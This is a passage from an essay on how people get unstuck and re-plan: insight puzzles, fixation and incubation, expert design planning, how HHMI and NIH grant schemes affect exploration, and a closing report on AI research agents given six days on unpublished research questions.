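Other psychologists think that people solve these puzzles by the same kind of search they use for algebra or chess. In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed the progress-monitoring theory, which says that people use two rules. They choose the move that seems to bring them closest to the goal, and they check whether they are progressing fast enough to finish with the moves they have left. They look for a different kind of move only when their progress is too slow.

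Their main example asks people to join nine dots, arranged in a 3 × 3 square, with four connected straight lines. Most people keep their lines inside the square. The first line can cover three dots, which leaves six dots for three lines, or two each. The second and third lines each cover two more, but the last line can reach only one of the remaining two dots without leaving the square. Because every earlier line covered enough dots, the solver had no reason to try anything else until then.

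In the usual solution, two of the lines extend beyond the square, and the four lines cover three, two, two and two new dots. The first three lines cover as many dots as in the failed attempt. An overseer who counted dots would rate both attempts equally until the last line. To prefer the right one before then, the overseer would need to know why leaving the square matters. The theory also explains why people who plan further ahead do better, since they discover sooner that the last line will fail.

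Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba had already questioned whether insight was a special process. They found that telling people the supposedly crucial insight did not guarantee they would solve the puzzle. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a puzzle may need other steps, so a person can have the insight and still fail. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2004), in *What makes an insight problem?*, found that people working on coin puzzles chose whichever moves seemed to bring them closer to the goal, whether or not the solution needed an insight. They suggested that part of the feeling of insight comes from redescribing the solution after finding it. Ormerod and Ross likewise argue for studying the feeling separately from the process that produces discoveries. If they are right, a solver whose ratings stay flat may still be making progress, for instance by ruling out approaches.

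*Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* (Jones, 2003) applied both theories to a puzzle that neither side had used. It found some support for each, but representational change predicted performance better. The coin study mentioned earlier, in which people try to turn a triangle of ten pennies upside down by moving only three, suggests that people need both processes. In four groups of 30 people, removing a mistaken assumption substantially raised the solution rate only when people also had a criterion for telling which moves were promising. A planner who gives a stuck worker a new way of seeing the problem may therefore also have to supply a way of searching for the solution.

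### Fixation, breaks and fresh solvers

Staying with a problem can make it harder to solve. Psychologists call this fixation, and something similar can happen to AI agents. Scientific American describes experiments by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and others in which chess masters had to find the quickest checkmate. The position allowed a famous mate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Masters who noticed the famous mate usually missed the quicker one. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the famous mate no longer worked, masters found the quicker one.

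Bilalić and colleagues (2008) estimated that the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest experts were the least affected, so knowing more about the game does not simply make people more rigid. Because the familiar solution worked, the players had little reason to think they were stuck.

People who are stuck often put a problem aside, and sometimes the answer comes to them later. Psychologists call this incubation. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that the unconscious mind went on working during the break. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, prefer simpler explanations. The solver may have been tired and needed rest. She may forget the details of approaches that failed, and so stop repeating them, while remembering useful facts she learned. Something she sees during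 the break may also remind her of what she needs. Or she may have gone on thinking about the problem and forgotten doing so. One scientist they quote believed he had been reading a detective story when an idea came to him, but worked out that he had stared at the same page for nearly three quarters of an hour.

Kaplan and Davidson found that experiments on incubation contradicted one another, and blamed this on differences in the tasks, the length and timing of the breaks, and what people already knew. Twenty years later Sio and Ormerod combined 117 studies and found that breaks helped modestly, by 0.29 standard deviations on average. A typical person who took a break would do better than about 61% of those who worked straight through.

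If forgetting is part of the reason, replacing a stuck worker might help even more, because a new solver has nothing to forget. But she also lacks the useful facts the first solver learned. Ought's relay got stuck despite a constant supply of new players, so new people alone may not be enough. The first solver's notes may also pass on the fixation. In a 1991 study by David Jansson and Steven Smith, designers who saw a flawed example tended to copy its flaws, even when the instructions ruled them out. A planner could reduce this risk by letting a newcomer try the problem before showing her the notes.

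Outside help works best when it contradicts how the solver already sees the problem. *Cognitive conflict and restructuring* describes a magic trick in which a ball seems to multiply. Viewers assume they are seeing several solid balls, so they can't work out the trick. A picture of a rabbit with its young fits that assumption and does not help. In pilot studies, pictures that conflicted with viewers' assumptions about such tricks roughly doubled the number of solutions. The researchers could choose these pictures because they knew how the tricks worked. A colleague in a laboratory usually doesn't know the answer but may still have different assumptions. Baker's immunologists often explained one another's surprises.

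Fixation is a reason to have more than one person look at a problem, but it doesn't require anyone to leave a project for good. A researcher who keeps revising the plan can take a break, or show the problem to an outsider and stay responsible for what happens next.

### From minutes to years

VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, points out that most research on problem solving used tasks that take minutes or hours. Metcalfe and Wiebe hoped that small puzzles could model scientific insight, and chose ones that needed little work besides the insight. Scientists usually have to do a lot of other work, such as building an instrument or checking whether a strange result recurs.

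Someone solving a puzzle also has all the information she needs, and somebody else knows the answer, so she has good reason to think that a new description will help. The Glasgow physicists could not have solved their problem by thinking differently about sapphire, because they lacked the skill to suspend it. A researcher who is stuck may need a new idea, a better thread or a different research question, and the puzzle experiments do not show how to tell which of these she needs. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, argues that even the search for strategies that work across puzzles failed.

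Öllinger and Knoblich compare everyday insight with Albert Einstein's work on relativity. Einstein had much the same expertise as other physicists, but used a thought experiment to combine known theories and findings in a new way. The comparison makes it plausible that representational change matters in science, but it doesn't show how often scientists get stuck for this reason, or whether a ten-minute break in a laboratory experiment resembles a year spent on another subject.

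Mathematics has an example closer to the checkerboard. For about two thousand years, people tried to derive Euclid's fifth postulate, about parallel lines, from his other assumptions. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians described geometries in which the other assumptions hold and the fifth does not, which showed that no derivation was possible. Many new people had taken up the problem over those centuries, often knowing that others had failed, and most still looked for a derivation.

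## How expert designers planned a lift control system

Unlike people solving the checkerboard puzzle, who know from the start what they are being asked, designers usually get an incomplete brief and have to discover what is missing. Software engineers have long recommended working top-down, which means deciding what the system must do, dividing it into large parts, dividing those into smaller ones, and leaving the detailed instructions until last. If experts worked this way, a manager could hand out the parts as soon as the first division was complete. In 1990 Raymonde Guindon published a study of whether they do, based on a problem about lifts.

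### Jumping between levels of detail

The brief was to design the logic that moves several lifts between the floors of a building. Passengers press a button inside the lift to choose a floor, and people waiting on a floor press a button to go up or down. The lifts must eventually answer every call and give all floors equal priority. Each lift also has an emergency button, which alerts the building's manager and puts that lift out of service.

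Guindon gave professional software designers two hours to produce a design that a competent programmer could implement, and asked them to think aloud. She analysed three of the recordings in detail, classifying each step by its level, from everyday scenarios and requirements down to high-level, medium-level and low-level parts of the solution. Strictly top-down work would move down through these levels in order. The designers often jumped instead, for example from a broad decision to a small detail and back up to a requirement they had only just thought of. Guindon concluded that these jumps were a natural result of starting with a poorly defined problem rather than a bad habit. She thought top-down work suited designers who already knew the right way to divide the problem.

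The lift brief could cause such a jump. Suppose a designer gives each lift its own list of calls to answer. Later, while working out the details of what the emergency button should do, she notices that the stopped lift's list still includes a call from the sixth floor. The brief requires the lifts to answer that call eventually but does not mention passing calls from one lift to another, so she adds this as a requirement. She finds it easier to meet if one central list holds the calls from all the floors, and she changes her first decision about the whole system.

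### Planning a day of errands

Guindon's explanation drew on an earlier idea about planning in general. In *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978) proposed that people plan opportunistically, working on whichever part of the plan looks most promising at the moment. They collected 30 think-aloud recordings from five people planning errands in an imaginary town and analysed one closely.

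The planner in that recording is leaving a health club at 11:00 and must collect his car by 5:30. He has a map and a list of errands, including a film, lunch with a friend and fresh vegetables. He begins by looking for the nearest errand, notices that several are in the southeast of the town, and decides to head that way. The experimenter then points out a nearby restaurant and flower shop that he has overlooked, so he decides to start with a group of errands in the northwest. When he gets to the grocery in this plan, he realises that vegetables will rot if he carries them around all day. Without the grocery, the northwest has too little to fill the time before lunch, so he goes back to his first plan.

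He also adds errands because they are on his way. A short cut takes him past the newsstand, so he decides to buy a gardening magazine, an errand he had classed as unimportant. In the end he fits everything in, with 25 minutes to spare before the film. To avoid wasting even more time, he buys the vegetables before the film after all, reasoning that they spoil more slowly than ice cream.

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth explain this with a model in which many mental "specialists" post suggestions on a shared blackboard. One might suggest a route while another estimates how long an errand will take, and either suggestion can prompt a decision at a higher or lower level. They also simulated the model on a computer, as described in *Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth, 1979). They call the model largely speculative. The experimenter's interruption also caused one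 of the planner's biggest changes of direction, so the recording doesn't show only what he would have done alone.

The planner changed his mind several times without making the trip. The map and the list contained nearly everything he needed, and he found the problem with the vegetables by imagining the trip. He finished with a timetable that someone else could have followed. A disorderly planning session can therefore still produce a plan in advance. The result is different when the missing information can come only from doing the work, as with the temperature of the trout river.

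Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth expected people to plan top-down when a task was familiar and tightly constrained. In a study they cite, people planning dinner menus chose the type of meal first, then the courses, the dishes and the accompaniments. But expertise alone did not produce this order. In another study they cite, an expert molecular geneticist planning experiments responded to events far more than the researchers had anticipated. He sometimes made an extra observation because the equipment was already set up.

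### Deciding what the problem is

Both the errand planner and Guindon's designers began with a written task. The philosopher Donald Schön was interested in what professionals do before they have one, which he called "problem setting". They decide what to pay attention to in a confusing situation and what would count as improving it. Herbert Simon had described design as a search for the best solution within given constraints. As Matuschak notes, Schön's main criticism of Simon was that professionals often have to work out which problem to solve.

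Schön's best-known example comes from an architecture school. A student was designing a primary school for a sloping site and could not make the building fit the slope. Her teacher told her to impose a regular layout on the site, even an arbitrary one, which she could break up later. He then sketched how her L-shaped groups of classrooms would step down the hill. Her problem changed from fitting a building to the land to seeing how a chosen layout would work there. Schön calls the teacher Quist and the student Petra, names that Roger Simmonds invented when he observed the class, according to Schön and Wiggins in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*.

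Schön (1992) describes designing as a kind of conversation in which the designer "sees", "moves" and "sees" again. Each sketch has consequences the designer did not intend, and these may show that she has set the wrong problem. According to the review *The Reflective Practitioner (Part II)*, Schön holds that professionals judge a problem they have set by asking, for instance, whether they can solve it, whether they like the result, and whether it fits their basic values.

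Petra knew she was stuck, but Quist chose the new problem in one review session, using her drawings and her explanation. He had not worked on the design himself, so an experienced visitor can sometimes re-plan a project from the record and a short conversation. Whether Petra should accept his layout depends on what she wanted the school to be like.

### Litter on a Dutch train

Schön's examples show what reframing looks like but not how often it happens when several designers get the same brief. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, reported on nine industrial designers with five to 20 years' experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. The experimenter had prepared single-topic information sheets and handed each one over when the designer asked about its topic.

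All nine designers interpreted the assignment differently. In the 26th minute, one thought of replacing the train's litter bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that would be outside the assignment. Then it occurred to him that the toilets already worked this way. He asked about them and was shocked to learn that they emptied onto the track. He decided to change that too, began to design a container that would suck in litter and compress it, and asked to discuss his new interpretation with the railway company.

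Another designer noticed in the 20th minute that the brief mentioned a litter "system", and concluded that he also had to plan how staff would empty the bins. Later he went back to the existing method of emptying them, and he dropped the idea of building a bin into the seat because he was short of time.

Five design teachers gave these two designers the highest overall marks, 6.6 and 7.0 out of ten, while nobody else scored above 5.6. Dorst and Cross presented the two as particularly clear examples of something all nine designers did, so the marks do not show that changing a brief improves a design.

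All nine also decided to keep newspapers out of the bins. They reached this idea by combining facts from different sheets: newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, passengers left them on luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was considering recycling. Each designer thought the idea was original and expected it to beat any competitor. In an earlier study with the same assignment, all 21 students had thought of it as well.

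Dorst and Cross explain such moments with a model by Mary Lou Maher and her colleagues, in which the problem and the solution develop together, or "co-evolve". The designer notices a pattern in part of the problem that suggests part of a solution, in this case a separate place for newspapers. Working on that solution changes how the designer sees the problem, which leads to changes in the solution, until the two fit. The experienced designers found the pattern by asking a standard set of questions and noting answers they would not expect in an ordinary project, much as KEKADA picked out surprising results.

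All 30 people had this idea, which shows that a new idea can feel like a personal leap and still be predictable. A newcomer with the same sheets would almost certainly have had it too, but four assistants with one sheet each might not have. Some designers then added a newspaper rack to the bin, while others planned for a whole compartment, carriage or train, so the idea did not determine the next step.

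Later research supports the general model. Ball and Christensen (2019), in *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition*, list co-evolution among the well-supported design strategies. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found that it occurred regularly in a working design team and that the team leader often started it. Another study of problem exploration in creative designs compared 252 design problems with the designers' own versions of them. Many of these examples came from award-winning products, so they can't show how often changing the problem fails to help.

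### The case that experts mostly follow a structure

In *Structured and opportunistic processing in design* (1995), Linden Ball and Thomas Ormerod doubted that experts were as opportunistic as Guindon and others believed. They argued that researchers had defined opportunism too loosely and often applied the word to a mixture of two orderly methods. These are breadth-first work, in which the designer outlines every part at one level before detailing any of them, and depth-first work, in which she finishes one part before starting the next. A designer who outlines the whole lift system and then explores the emergency routine in depth, to see whether the outline is workable, will appear to jump between levels, but she may have a plan to return to.

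For *Control Strategies Used By Expert Program Designers*, Lang and Ormerod (1995) recorded four expert programmers designing a program to collect statistics from a traffic survey. They made the task harder than the usual laboratory exercise by enlarging it until any solution would have at least five levels. They then checked whether a given method would allow each move from one part of the design to another. The methods they considered included "children-first", in which the designer lists the immediate subparts of one part, completes them one by one in the same way, and then goes on to the next part.

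| Methods allowed | Average share of moves that fit |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first only | 53% |
| Children-first only | 56% |
| Depth-first only | 68% |
| Breadth-first or depth-first | 82% |
| Children-first or depth-first | 82% |
| Any of the three | 85% |

A researcher who expected breadth-first work would have counted 47% of these moves as departures from the plan, but only 18% after allowing for a second method. In nearly half of that 18%, the programmer either moved to a part whose parent they had recognised but not yet written, or returned to the plan after a detour. Programmers made about 2% of all moves to exploit an analogy.

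Lang and Ormerod think experts choose the method with the lowest expected cost, which they define as

difficulty of the method + (chance of incompatible parts × cost of creating and fixing them).

Depth-first work is easier because the designer has less to keep in mind, but she may complete one part before discovering that another conflicts with it. The programmers tended to use it for easy parts, where a mistake would take little work to fix, and for parts that were alternatives to each other. They were more likely to use the children-first method for difficult parts. Ball, Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern among electronics engineers designing integrated circuits. The engineers departed only slightly from a top-down, breadth-first order, and many of the departures were quick explorations of a tentative solution.

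However, a rule that allows more moves will fit more of them, even if the designer moves at random, and Lang and Ormerod don't report how many random moves would fit. Their task was also deeper than earlier ones but not necessarily vaguer. Guindon attributed the jumps to the lift problem being poorly defined, so orderly work on a clearer problem does not refute that explanation.

Both sides expect jumps, so counting them cannot settle the disagreement. Researchers could learn more by asking designers at regular intervals what they intend to do next and why, then giving them a useful but unrelated piece of information at a random moment. If Ball and Ormerod are right, experts should usually note the information and finish what they are doing, unless it affects a part they already consider risky. They should also return to their outline after a detour. If Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth are right,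 experts should often follow the information at once and reorganise the plan around it, even when the old plan was going well.

The order in which a designer works is also a poor measure of re-planning. She can work on the parts in an unusual order and still build exactly what she first intended, or she can replace the problem in the first five minutes and then work strictly top-down.

### What the designers could have delegated

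Lang and Ormerod's programmers used Prolog, which let them write each part as a separate module. A part could therefore affect its siblings, the other subparts of the same parent, but was unlikely to affect anything else. Once a programmer had listed the siblings and decided what each should provide, a short-horizon worker could have written one of them without knowing about the rest of the program. In a language that lets distant parts affect each other, the designer would have to settle more of the structure before handing over any part.

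On the lift system, this moment comes after the designer has decided where the system will store calls. Before then, she could ask someone to explore the emergency routine for an hour, provided she asked them to report anything the brief had failed to cover as well as write working code. She would have to be available to read the results, since they might change the parts she was about to give to other people.

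The train designers could have sent one assistant to collect the facts about newspapers at the start, and had another draw the rack once they had chosen where it should go. The designer who wanted to replace the toilets could not have delegated that decision to either assistant. He also did not treat it as entirely his own, and asked to consult the railway first.

The errand planner could have given a helper his whole timetable as soon as he finished it. But if the three o'clock film had been sold out, the helper would have needed to know that the planner had wanted to buy the vegetables last and had put them before the film only to fill a gap.

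## Long flexible funding compared with project grants

Scientists who want to change direction depend on their funders, and some funders allow much more change than others. Economists have compared two ways of funding American biologists. One pays for a specified project, and the other supports a person for years and leaves the choice of project open.

### How the two schemes treat a change of plan

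The NIH, the US medical research funder, spends half its grant money on a project grant called the R01. According to Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) in *NIH Peer Review*, applicants propose a project, and a panel of scientists scores it on its importance, method, novelty, team and setting. About one application in five succeeds, and the average award is $1.7 million over three to five years.

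The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, chooses people to fund rather than projects. Its investigators stay at their own universities and can quickly move money from a failing approach to a new one.

| | HHMI appointment | NIH project grant (R01) |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A scientist with a broad research programme | A project with defined results to deliver |
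| Length in the 1990s | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| First review | Lenient, and more interested in new, uncertain projects than in achievements | Unforgiving of failure |
| After a failed review | Two more years of support | Money stops at once |

The difference between the two kinds of funding is smaller in practice. NIH reviewers want to see early results, so applicants have often finished two of their three aims before they apply. They can then use some of the grant to prepare the next application. HHMI investigators can also hold R01 grants.

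In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and they advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He had been able to ignore the reviewers' plan under the grant, but he believed the NIH would have abruptly ended his funding if the evidence had come too late.

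### Why a funder has to tolerate early failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out what a funder must promise before someone will take a risk like Capecchi's. In his model, a researcher works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. She can use a known method, try a new one or make no effort, and the funder sees only the results.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. There is a 50% chance that the new method is good and succeeds 80% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is useless and never succeeds. Its chance of success on the first attempt is therefore 40%, lower than the known method's 50%. But a success shows that the new method is good, which raises its chance on later attempts to 80%. After a failure, the researcher does best to return to the known method. The table gives the expected number of successes for 100 researchers.

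| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method in both periods | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| New method first, known method after a failure | 40 | 32 + 30 | 102 |
| Known method, support ends after a failure | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| New method, support ends after a failure | 40 | 32 | 72 |

If p is the known method's chance of success, q the new method's first chance and s its chance after one success, trying the new method is worthwhile when

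q ≥ p − p(s − p)/(1 + s − p).

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.8, q has to be at least 38.5%. The researcher should accept slightly worse odds at first because she learns something she can use later. She should accept even worse odds if she has more periods ahead of her or colleagues who could also use the new method.

The last two rows of the table cover the case where failure ends her support. The new method then gives her fewer successes than the known one, so if she is paid by results, she has a reason to avoid it. The funder would still get 102 successes if the first researchers tried the new method and someone else was hired to use the known method after each failure. So the harm comes from researchers avoiding the new method for fear of being replaced, and a worker who did not mind being replaced would not have that reason to avoid it.

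In Manso's example, the funder should pay for two successes in a row, which are more common with the new method than with the known one (32% against 25%). An early failure is also more common with the new method (60% against 50%), but it is a weaker sign that someone tried it. Early success is a poor choice because it is more common with the known method (50% against 40%). The funder should also pay for a success that follows a failure, to keep the researcher working. If the new method were riskier, an early failure could be the better sign, and the funder might have to pay for the failure itself. It would then have to reward later success too, or the researcher could collect the money by doing nothing.

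A funder that can offer only one-period contracts can get people to use the known method, but may be unable to get them to try a new one. Suppose that a worker who makes no effort still succeeds 20% of the time, and that the two methods take equal effort. Then no series of one-period contracts will persuade her to try the new method first, because a reward for early success large enough to stop her idling would make the known method even more attractive. So if short-horizon workers care about their pay, judging each on a single task will discourage them from trying anything that brings benefits only in a later task.

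Telling people that they are allowed to fail does not always persuade them. Manso mentions a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches and had orders to fail 30% of the time. In its first year it failed only 10% of the time, and its leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often.

The model only covers changes of method, not changes of research question, because both methods aim at the same kind of success. A researcher who changes her question also changes what counts as success, and a funder who agreed to pay for one result may not want the other.

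### Seventy-three investigators and their comparison groups

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for these effects in real careers. They took 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and followed their publications through 2006. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked on NIH grants.

Before their appointments, the HHMI investigators had already published, on average, 2.3 times as many papers in the most cited 1% as the prizewinners. Azoulay and colleagues used two methods to make the comparison fairer. In the first, they estimated how likely HHMI was to appoint each scientist, based on factors including age, degree, NIH funding and important papers written without a mentor. They then gave more weight in the average to prizewinners with a higher estimated chance of appointment.

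The second method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If the investigators went from four highly cited papers a year to seven, and the weighted prizewinners from three to four, the estimated effect of the appointment would be two papers a year, a gain of three minus a gain of one. This estimate is right only if both groups would have gained equally without the appointment. Nobody can observe that, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the appointments.

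By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total output by 39% and their number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more "flops", meaning papers that were cited less, adjusting for year of publication, than the scientist's least-cited earlier work.

For the first three years, the two groups published about the same number of papers in the most cited 5%. Azoulay and colleagues point out in their 2012 essay that the investigators began to publish more of these papers than the other group only four or five years after appointment. A funder that reviewed them after three years would have seen no benefit.

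The investigators also seem to have changed topics more. Their papers used newer keywords than the prizewinners' papers, the keywords changed more after appointment, and a wider range of journals cited the work. However, according to a critique on the science blog Nintil, the difference in the age of the keywords was about 0.027 years, or ten days. New keywords also don't show whether a biologist has found a new question or adopted a new technique to answer an old one, since both changes bring new words.

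In 2009, MIT News described a second comparison group from an early draft of the study, made up of 92 scientists with MERIT awards. The NIH gives these awards to holders of highly rated R01 grants to extend their funding, typically by three years. The HHMI investigators published about as many papers in the top 5% as this group, but 50% more in the top 1%. Because a MERIT award gives a scientist more time for one project, this comparison comes closer to separating the effect of freedom from the effect of time. The separation is incomplete because the two funders chose different people and gave them different amounts of money.

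### Whether the appointment made the difference

HHMI may have picked people who were about to do their best work. Its judges interviewed candidates and knew far more about them than a publication list shows. According to Nintil, the model that Azoulay and colleagues used for the weighting explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Some prizewinners in the comparison group may have looked equally promising because they had just had a few lucky years. Their output would then have fallen back to normal, making the HHMI appointments look more effective than they were. The number of top papers in the comparison group did decline.

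Azoulay and colleagues checked some of this by asking HHMI's administrators what the judges looked for and including those criteria in their analysis where they could. They also found that the two groups had been similar before appointment in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them, so the investigators were not obviously more adventurous to begin with. Universities nominated the candidates at that time, which made it less likely that adventurous scientists had put themselves forward. But the universities may have known what HHMI liked, and Azoulay and colleagues concede that the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new.

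They rely most on the 35% increase in flops, since a scientist who is simply more talented should have fewer of them. This argument is weakened by the fact that the investigators published 39% more papers altogether, so the share of flops could have stayed about the same.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Nintil calls it perhaps too good to be true. It notes that a version of the calculation less sensitive to earlier trends gives 43% more papers in the top 1%, instead of 96%. That would still be a large effect for a funding scheme.

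Money and prestige could also explain part of the difference. Nintil puts an HHMI appointment at about $1 million a year, while the average R01 in 2012 was between $340,000 and $570,000. A famous appointment also attracts good students. The HHMI investigators trained an average of 1.13 scientists who went on to win early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the NIH prizewinners. Such students may have produced some of the new ideas, whether or not the investigator had changed plans.

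The NIH also funds people rather than projects through its Pioneer Award, which lasts five years and cannot be renewed. An evaluation that Nintil summarises asked 94 experts to rate papers by 35 Pioneers, by unsuccessful finalists for the award and by other scientists. The Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators and better than the finalists, who did better than ordinary R01 holders with similar records. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the award lets scientists plan further ahead, because Pioneers must compete for R01 grants again after five years. If their work still improved, freedom or money may have mattered more than time. But the winners were already slightly stronger than the finalists before the award. For the same money, a random set of R01 grants also usually produced more citations in total.

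In interviews with 21 Pioneers, seven said they had changed what they planned to study, and six thought their project had failed. Without the same figures for R01 holders, we can't tell whether the award made scientists more likely to change their plans. Among applicants who did not win the award, 80% did at least part of their proposed research with other funding or none.

Azoulay told MIT News that the study did not conclude that the NIH should become a version of HHMI. He said it was an open question how much science needs exploration and how much it needs work that builds on what is already known. He and his colleagues also doubt that the results would hold for less exceptional scientists.

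Even a perfect comparison of the two schemes could not show what happens when researchers are replaced, because the HHMI investigators and the prizewinners all ran their own laboratories and none handed an unfinished project to someone new. In both groups, the same researchers stayed with the work and revised their plans. The groups differed in how freely they could revise them, how long they could wait before someone judged the results, and how much money they had.

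### An experiment with a lemonade stand

Azoulay and colleagues want funders to settle such questions by assigning schemes at random, as doctors do with treatments. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, did this on a small scale at Harvard. In their experiments, each of 379 participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing from over six million combinations of location, price, and the drink's colour, sugar and lemon content.

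Everyone started with a letter from the previous manager, who recommended the business district and a recipe that had worked well there, but admitted to never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but the recommended recipe did badly there, so anyone who moved had to change several things at once and would probably lose money at first.

One group received a fixed wage and another received half of the profits from all 20 rounds. A third received half of the profits from the last ten rounds only, so early losses did not reduce their pay. Two more groups had the same terms as the third, except that the game ended after ten rounds if profits were too low. One of these groups received compensation if that happened.

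| Pay | Rounds 1 to 10 spent away from the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Half of late profits | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of late profits, with a threat of early ending | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with compensation | 59% | 65% |

People paid only for late profits earned less on average than those in the fixed-wage and all-profits groups, but their stands made the most money. So more generous pay can't explain their success, though it might explain HHMI's. Those on a fixed wage had no reason to fear failure either, but they spent less time on each decision and kept poorer notes.

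To test whether the pay scheme had itself hinted that exploring was a good idea, Ederer and Manso repeated the experiment with 70 people who saw two of the schemes and rolled a die to learn which one they would get. Of those who got the late-profits scheme, 69% ended at the school. The benefit of compensation is less certain. The last column of the table leaves out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included them, using their location after round ten, the difference between the last two groups could have been due to chance.

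All the participants were newcomers with a written record that correctly showed which possibilities nobody had explored. Most of those paid for late profits used that information to find a better location, while most of those paid for profits in every round stayed close to the old plan. A newcomer who fails to choose a good next step may therefore have understood the record but had no reason to take the risk. However, the goal of making a profit never changed, and running a simulated lemonade stand for an hour is much simpler than running a laboratory.

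### Whether a longer grant is enough

HHMI has since lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, saying that this lets researchers take more risk. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested that idea in a survey of professors at the 150 American institutions with the most research funding. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of random length and amount, up to ten years and $2 million, and said how it would change their work. Everyone could spend the money on any research project, so only the length and amount varied.

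Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. This fits Manso's account, in which people explore when they will not lose their job for failing. Longer grants also made professors in general less concerned with speed. Professors offered more money were more inclined to enlarge existing projects and less inclined to choose projects unrelated to their current work.

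All these effects were small. Making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger changed the share of professors choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. On average, professors valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably has more influence on who applies than on what the winners do.

The professors were answering questions about hypothetical grants, and a professor who expects to win other grants may not care much how long any one lasts. HHMI's change was also larger, at 40%. Still, this is the only one of these studies that separates the length of a grant from the freedom it allows, and it gives little reason to think that extra years alone would make researchers change their plans more boldly.

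### Programmes that set milestones

Some funders have done well with almost the opposite approach to HHMI's. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. A DARPA programme manager sets an ambitious technical goal, hires several teams to work towards it, and gives them milestones. The manager can stop paying a team that misses its milestones and give the money to one with a better approach.

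A mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), which Nintil discusses, supports this way of working. In the model, a funder who wants breakthroughs does best to start many projects and stop those that do not soon show promise. Nintil objects that the model takes the supply of projects as given. Scientists propose what they expect to get funded, and if they know that funders stop slow projects early, they may never propose one.

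The lemonade experiment suggests that this objection applies when people can reach the target by playing safe. The threat of early termination discouraged exploration partly because people could make the required profit without leaving the business district. Ederer and Manso chose the threshold for that reason, and say that their prediction depends on it. If no known method can reach a milestone, playing safe offers no protection. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and no entrant covered even eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a 132-mile race the next year, and five vehicles finished. The reward depended entirely on success, but the teams had no safe option to fall back on.

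When a funder stops a project, it also matters how much support the researcher keeps. A researcher who loses one DARPA contract but keeps her university post is in a similar position to the participants who received compensation, or to an HHMI investigator with two years of support left. She risks much less than someone whose salary depends on the grant.

Unlike HHMI, DARPA also divides the work between teams, which can have shorter horizons than the programme, and a manager, who compares their results and re-plans. Managers usually leave after three to five years, so a long programme may also need a successor who can take over the planning. The teams' milestones make the handover easier, because everyone can see whether a vehicle has crossed the desert. Milestones would have helped Fleming less, because finding a mould would not have met any milestone in his study of staphylococci.

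## What AI research agents do after an unexpected result

HHMI investigators have years of support and can drop a plan that isn't working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Princeton University, gave AI research agents similar freedom for six days. An AI research agent is a language model with tools for searching the literature, writing programs and running experiments on computers, and it can work for days without a person choosing each step. Each agent received a research question, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for computing. The researchers kept the logs, so we can follow what each agent did after its first ideas failed.

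### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper, so it could not look up the answer. The researchers behind the paper had spent months on the same question, and they graded the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

One question was about a language model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether researchers can separate these habits into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its predictions can get worse when new cases differ from its examples, and the correct answers needed to check them may not arrive for a long time. The agent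 had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed in harmless ways.

Both main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections, but they thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of hours of computing and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

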